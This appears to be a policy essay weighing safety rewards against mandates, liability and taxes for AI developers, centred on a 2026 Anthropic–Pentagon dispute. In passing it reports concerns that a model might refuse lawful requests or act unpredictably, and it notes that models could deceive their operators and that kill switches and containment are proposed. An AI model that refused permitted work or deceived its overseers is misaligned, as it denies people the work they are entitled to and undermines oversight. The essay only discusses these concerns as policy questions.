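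Judge Karen Henderson dissented, noting that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggests that it means deceptive acts and not "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words suggest that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

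The majority's reading could affect other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. An official who considered such a refusal a danger to military operations could try to exclude any of these developers. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

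The difference between the laws explains why the courts disagreed about the definition, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. That difference doesn't explain why they disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to the ban. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public.

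The two courts also gave different weight to officials' statements. Lin treated the public attacks as direct evidence of motive. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and asked whether the Pentagon still had a valid concern about an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Under that approach, a political motive matters less if the government also has an acceptable reason. Officials can nearly always find an acceptable reason to doubt a frontier model, because nobody can fully predict how one will behave.

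### Declining to buy and excluding a company

Lin described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The dispute was about measures that went beyond choosing a vendor.

| Measure | What it stops | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The Pentagon's own purchases | Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do this |
| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic's supply of products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin set it aside |
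| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems, by its staff or contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Trump's directive | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it |

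Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company with both military and civilian customers may find it easier to stop using them than to prove that nobody used Claude in its military work.

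A developer that turns down a government reward can risk losing more than the reward. After Anthropic turned down a contract term, the government also tried to cut it off from other customers. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. A developer that expects such treatment may agree to terms it considers unsafe, even if the contract is worth little.

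### The order against "woke AI"

The Trump administration had already used purchasing power to promote its own idea of a trustworthy model. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" models give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models do not slant their answers towards what the order calls dogmas, and its main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these principles and didn't fix the problem, the supplier must pay to remove the model.

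In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as a summary of how the model works and an acceptable use policy. Suppliers also have to give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

Part of this is ordinary reliability, since a tax agency needs a model that gets facts right and admits when it doesn't know, whichever party is in power. The order also cited a real failure, an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. The burden on suppliers is modest because the guidance relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't require developers to hand over their models' inner workings.

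The neutrality principle is harder to apply consistently. The order labels one set of ideas a dogma, and a later president could label another. If a user asks why two groups have different average incomes, one official might consider an answer about discrimination factual while another considers it ideological, and they have no test for neutrality that both would have to accept. The GSA's AI clause has since raised the same difficulty, because it lets the government test for "ideological content" without defining the term.

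### A power that passes to the next government

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told agencies to guard against discrimination by automated systems. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term in January 2025, and in July 2025 he signed the order against "woke AI". Work that the Biden administration had encouraged as a protection against bias could now be seen as a source of it. Biden's administration had also set up the AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models. In June 2025, Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

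Officials can change what a safety score means without changing the scoring system. In the tax agency's tender, Bidder B beat Bidder A by 80.6 points to 79.0 because B scored 85 for safety and A scored 50. Suppose B earned its score through strict limits on how customers may use the model, and a new government then redefines safety as being available for every lawful purpose. If the two safety scores change places, A wins by 86.0 to 73.6, even though neither company has changed its product and the officials have followed the published criteria.

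Changes like this aren't necessarily favouritism. Voters may elect a government because they want different priorities, and a defence department can sincerely value availability more than a supplier's caution. A change becomes favouritism if officials use the new definition as a pretext for helping a political ally or punishing a critic. Lin's findings describe punishment of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit's describe a genuine disagreement about a contract. Two courts saw the same dispute differently, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell a pretext from a sincere change in priorities.

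Uncertainty about the next government also weakens the reward. Suppose a developer could spend $12 million on a safeguard that would earn it an extra $4 million a year in profit from public contracts. If the preference lasted four years, the safeguard would bring in $16 million. If there were an even chance that a new government would drop the preference after two years, the expected return would fall to $12 million, just enough to break even. If the new government might also treat the safeguard as a defect, the developer would do better not to build it.

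Officials would have this power even without a safety reward. Hegseth acted under laws from 2010 and 2018 that have nothing to do with rewarding careful developers, and any government can change what it buys. But a reward scheme would give officials more ways to use the power, because developers would come to depend on the scheme's score, label or subsidy.

### Would safeguards hold?

Congress could define safety in law so that a president couldn't change the definition alone. The Anthropic case shows that the wording would matter a lot. Congress defined "supply chain risk" in both laws, but one definition uses "adversary" and the other "any person", and that difference helped produce opposite results. A law on safety rewards would be harder to misuse if it listed the qualities that earn points, such as resistance to theft. It could also state that a supplier's openly declared limits on use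 are not grounds for excluding it from other contracts. Congress couldn't update detailed tests fast enough to keep up with AI, but it could set the list of qualities in law and let an agency update the tests.

Independent scoring would have helped with part of the Pentagon dispute. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. An independent body could have measured how often Claude refuses lawful military requests and how often it makes dangerous mistakes when it acts without supervision. Both sides had made claims that such tests could check. Officials would still have to decide how much risk of a wrongful killing is acceptable and whether a company should have any say in it, because these questions can't be settled by testing. But they would have to decide openly, after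 seeing the results.

Some evidence suggests that insulating purchasing decisions from politics works. In *Partisan Procurement* (2021), Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis studied US federal contracts from 2003 to 2015. After the White House changed parties, turnover rose among the companies that won contracts, but only in the more politicised agencies. A new government may have good reasons to change suppliers, so turnover doesn't prove favouritism. Still, the difference between agencies suggests that who makes the award matters. An independent scorer would need similar protection, such as a fixed term, because a president who could dismiss the scorer could also influence the scores.

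Court review protected Anthropic in only one of its two cases, where Lin suspended the measures before her 23 days after the formal designation. In the other, under the 2018 law, the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It did not rule on the case itself until September, nearly seven months after the designation. In early September, days after Lin's ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

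Courts would help even less if a developer merely scored badly. Anthropic had a formal designation to challenge and angry public statements to cite as evidence. A company that lost a few points because officials had quietly changed a definition would have neither. It could protest if the agency ignored its published criteria, but usually not on the grounds that the criteria reflected a different idea of safety.

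When there are several public buyers, a developer rejected by one can still sell to others. California agreed to its half-price deal for Claude in June 2026, while the Pentagon's exclusion was in force. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. One buyer's mistaken or political definition of safety therefore affects only part of the market, and other buyers can show that a rejected model works well. However, developers may have to meet several sets of requirements, which is hardest for small ones.

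This protection fails if one buyer can stop the others from buying, as Trump's directive and Hegseth's order to contractors were meant to do. A law creating a safety reward could therefore limit the penalty for failing to earn it to the loss of that reward. An agency that wanted to exclude the developer from other work would have to use a separate process, give notice first and produce evidence of a specific danger. Under such a law, the Pentagon could still have refused to buy Claude, but it could not have used that refusal to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business.

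## Should rewards replace binding rules, prepare for them or accompany them?

A law that protects developers who turn down a reward also protects those who turn it down to skip precautions. Only a binding rule can require those developers to take precautions. Rewards could replace such rules, prepare for them or accompany them. Arbel's April 2026 essay makes the fullest case for starting with rewards.

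### Arbel's case for catalytic regulation

Arbel calls these rewards "catalytic regulation" because he hopes they will pay for some extra safety work and also change how developers compete. Washington treats AI as a race with China, and Arbel saw strong industry pressure against mandates and little political appetite for them. A tax credit or purchasing preference imposes no compliance costs and doesn't slow development, so a senator can support it without voting to restrict American companies. Arbel adds that the case for rewards gets stronger as the race intensifies.

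Tax rewards haven't been easy to pass either. Congress left the proposed safety credit out of its 2025 budget package. Purchasing conditions are easier to adopt because an agency can often do so without a new law, as the GSA did with its AI clause. Rewards also cost more when developers compete harder, because a developer that takes precautions then loses more business.

Arbel also thinks rewards would show regulators what to require. Nobody yet knows which precautions make a model safe, so a law written now might require the wrong ones. If rewards pay for better tests and more people who can run them, lawmakers can write a better rule later. Courts could also use the practices that rewards had made common to judge whether a developer accused of negligence took reasonable care.

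How much a government learns from a reward depends on the type of reward. Tax returns are confidential, so with a tax credit the tax authority would learn what developers spent, but other regulators would learn little about which research worked unless the law also required publication. Governments would also learn mainly about the developers that apply, which are probably more careful than the rest. Regulators might learn more from a modest rule requiring every developer to report its incidents.

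Rewards could also improve a company's culture, which affects what its engineers do when nobody is checking. Arbel points to organisations that manage dangerous technology reliably, such as nuclear plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear industry set up its own institute to spread good practice before regulators codified it. But the government already licensed reactors and could shut them down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. The US government runs air traffic control and aircraft carriers itself. In these examples, safety culture developed under binding authority, so they are weak evidence that it would develop without any.

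Anthropic's experience is closer to what Arbel has in mind. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some applicants name a practice to fit in. Amodei himself wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that although Anthropic had tried from the start to make companies compete on safety, he had become convinced that developers also needed to slow down.

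### Do rewards rule nothing out?

Finally, Arbel claims that rewards have little downside because they cost little and "foreclose nothing", so a government can use them now and add rules later. Rewards don't legally prevent a government from adding rules, but they can still make it less likely to do so.

Officials under pressure to act can point to a voluntary programme instead of acting. On 29 September 2026, leading developers signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The accord may not be the cause, since Congress hadn't passed such laws before it either.

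Companies can also use voluntary restraint to prevent a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies clean up just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worthwhile. US data on toxic releases fit the model, since companies cut their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups. The outcome can leave everyone better off, because nobody pays for a political fight. But with a safety subsidy, taxpayers would fund the restraint that helps a developer avoid a stricter rule.

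Lawmakers may also give up existing rules as part of a deal. Arbel's AI Safety Charter would offer "streamlined regulatory compliance" to leading firms. A bipartisan House bill of June 2026 proposed a much larger exchange. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required twice-yearly audits of four leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. If Congress attached a similar freeze to a tax credit, the credit would block many state rules on AI development.

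If a reward delays a binding rule even briefly, the delay can cancel the reward's benefit. Suppose AI causes 100 units of expected harm a year. A reward would cut that to 90, and a rule due in two years would cut it to 50. The reward prevents 20 units of harm before the rule arrives. But each year of delay adds 40 units, because harm stays at 90 instead of falling to 50. A six-month delay would therefore cancel the reward's benefit.

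Arbel's point about learning could reverse this result. If the reward delayed the rule by a year but led to a better one that cut harm to 45, the public would be 20 worse off when the rule began and would make up that loss over the next four years. Congress could avoid the delay by creating both in one law, with the reward starting immediately and the rule taking effect on a fixed date. Carmakers fitted head restraints to most new cars only after they knew when a rule requiring them would take effect.

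### Rewards, mandates, liability and taxes on risk

Governments have three other ways to make developers take more care. A mandate requires certain precautions, liability makes developers compensate the people they harm, and a tax on risk charges each developer according to the harm it is expected to cause.

| | Rewards | Mandates | Liability | Taxes on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cost | The payment, or the higher price of a safer bid | Inspectors and enforcement | Courts | Staff to estimate risk, though the tax raises money |
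| Reach over the least careful developer | None if it refuses | Strong if the rule covers it and officials enforce it | Only after harm, and only up to what it can pay | Strong if officials can measure its risk |
| Information needed | What counts as safety work, and what would have happened anyway | What minimum to require, and who meets it | What caused the harm, and whether the developer took reasonable care | How much harm to expect from each developer |
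| Speed | Months for purchasing terms, longer for a tax credit | Slow, since it needs a law, standards and staff | Already in force, but cases take years | Slow, since it needs a law and a method of measurement |
| Who bears the risk of error | Taxpayers, if the money buys nothing | Developers and customers if the rule is too strict, the public if it is too weak | Victims who can't prove their case or collect damages | Developers if the tax is too high, the public if it is too low |

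A tax on risk is the most attractive option in theory, because a developer could lower its bill by any method that made its models safer. But nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe even to within a factor of ten. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the right tax is $100 million a year. Officials who misjudged that chance by a factor of ten would charge $10 million or $1 billion.

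Liability needs no such estimate in advance. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies know more than officials about the risks they create, but fails when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes or is likely to escape a lawsuit. AI developers do know more than officials about their risks, but a developer that could pay at most $50 billion would expect the catastrophe above to cost it $5 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm.

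How well a mandate works depends on the agency that enforces it. A federal blueprint reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology would require the government to evaluate models before release. But the evaluator couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If the agency were understaffed, the requirement would become a formality.

Mandates may also exempt careless developers below a certain size. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz. A small company with a dangerous model would be exempt. For models that people can download, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government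 only a narrow path to regulation.

Arbel thinks rewards for customers can reach further, because foreign developers would want their American customers to qualify. He argues that US energy-efficiency credits had this effect on Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers. A mandate on everything sold in the United States would give foreign companies at least as strong a reason to comply. Neither the rewards nor the mandate would do much about a model people download for free.

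### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

A government can also reward certified developers by protecting them from lawsuits. It might cap damages or, more modestly, have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they voluntarily obtain certification from private bodies. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage, but the final law only lets a court take an audit into account.

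This kind of reward could persuade companies that would ignore a small subsidy, because a successful developer with many users has more to lose in court. It costs the treasury nothing directly. It could also encourage developers to investigate their own models, since a company may be reluctant to record a fault if the record could later help someone sue it. The United States already does something similar under the SAFETY Act of 2002, which lets the government limit the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology, provided they carry insurance.

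The main objection to rewarding certified developers with a cap on damages is that victims pay for it. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and a safeguard that costs $4 million a year would halve that chance. With full liability, the safeguard saves the developer $5 million a year in expected damages, so it is worth buying. If damages are capped at $200 million, it saves only $2 million a year, and the developer won't buy it unless certification requires it. Without the safeguard, expected harm is $10 million a year instead of $5 million, and victims bear $6 million of it without compensation.

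A liability cap is therefore defensible only if the certificate requires most of the precautions that matter, and no available test can confirm that it does for the worst risks. A presumption of reasonable care does less damage because an injured person could still win by showing that the developer knew about a fault the certificate had missed.

Amodei rejects this kind of protection, though Anthropic could expect to benefit from it. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI law should not shield companies from liability, and that liability alone won't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Arbel's suggestion about negligence cases fits this position better than a cap does, because it would make careless developers easier to sue without making careful ones harder to sue.

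### The June 2026 order and the argument over licensing

Six weeks after Arbel's essay appeared, federal policy became harder to describe as deregulation. President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but lets developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes.

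On 12 June, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took OpenAI's case as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. Think tanks on the right and left also concluded that the government was in effect licensing models, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

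The order gives officials no power to demand a licence. According to an analysis in Just Security, they would need authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block a permit system without it. But the administration had used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its models, which returned on 1 July. Other developers that saw this happen have a strong reason to cooperate with a review that is officially voluntary.

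The order is a poor example of a reward. Developers don't know what they would gain by submitting a model, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, because it is unpublished. For the same reason, other regulators can learn little from the reviews. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials who stand between a developer and its revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

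### Calls for mandatory standards

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason for wanting legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

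Anthropic's voluntary measures show how far one company will go without such a law. It has adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days, while the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone is 60 days. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The gap between the two waiting periods is consistent with a race in which a developer can be more cautious if its rivals must be too.

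David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture and added that Amodei's plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that companies use. The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would have exempted most of those models. VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be dangerous too, so an exemption that addresses Sacks's objection about them also makes the rules less protective.

California has moved faster than Congress. In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to consider placing independent verifiers inside large developers and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

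The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California published on 18 November, call for baseline standards set by the state and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. It could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

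### Does the political premise still hold?

Arbel assumed that politics left little room for anything except rewards. That is still partly true in Congress. In August, a Democratic congressman pushed for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By early December, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

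Elsewhere the premise has weakened. The White House still says it opposes regulation, but by June it was intervening company by company without clear rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry now miss the predictability of Biden-era regulation. Leading developers have also asked for limits they might once have opposed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that only softer measures once seemed possible and argues that evidence of danger has since changed that.

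Companies can support regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill, so these calls don't prove that a strong law would pass. The legislature could also reject or weaken California's recommendations. But a government can no longer assume that rewards are the only policy available, so it has to consider whether offering them would help or delay the rules that people are now proposing.

### The case for each answer

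The case for rewards instead of rules rests on distrust of the officials who would write and enforce the rules. Officials have withdrawn models from sale without published criteria, and the Pentagon tried to cut a developer off from other customers after a contract dispute. The power to block new models would give such officials more leverage, whereas a developer could refuse an ordinary subsidy and keep operating. A mistaken rule would also bind every developer and might last for decades, while a mistaken subsidy would waste money. This argument should persuade people who worry more about officials misusing their power than about careless developers whom rewards don't influence.

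Someone who wants binding rules may still think it is too early to write detailed ones. Existing tests can't show that a model won't deceive its operators, and California won't finish its criteria for independent verifiers until 2027. A state that required every developer to pass an inspection before competent inspectors were available would get delays or meaningless certificates. Rewards could pay for tests and for training the people who run them, much as federal purchasing standards gave car regulators a starting point. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) similarly sees the June order as scaffolding for a workable system that the president failed to make mandatory. To address the worry that rewards would delay binding rules, the law that created the rewards would need to set a date for the rules.

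The case for using both is that a law can require developers to report incidents and admit inspectors, but it can't make anyone discover how to stop a model from deceiving people. Grants can pay for that research, while rules bind the developers that would refuse a reward. Rules also make rewards cheaper, because developers no longer need compensation for business lost to less careful rivals. A government could set a minimum for every developer and award contract points for exceeding it, using two sets of standards like those the California Assembly described in an earlier draft of the state's auditing law. When a precaution became cheap and reliable, officials could make it compulsory and shift the reward to the next one.
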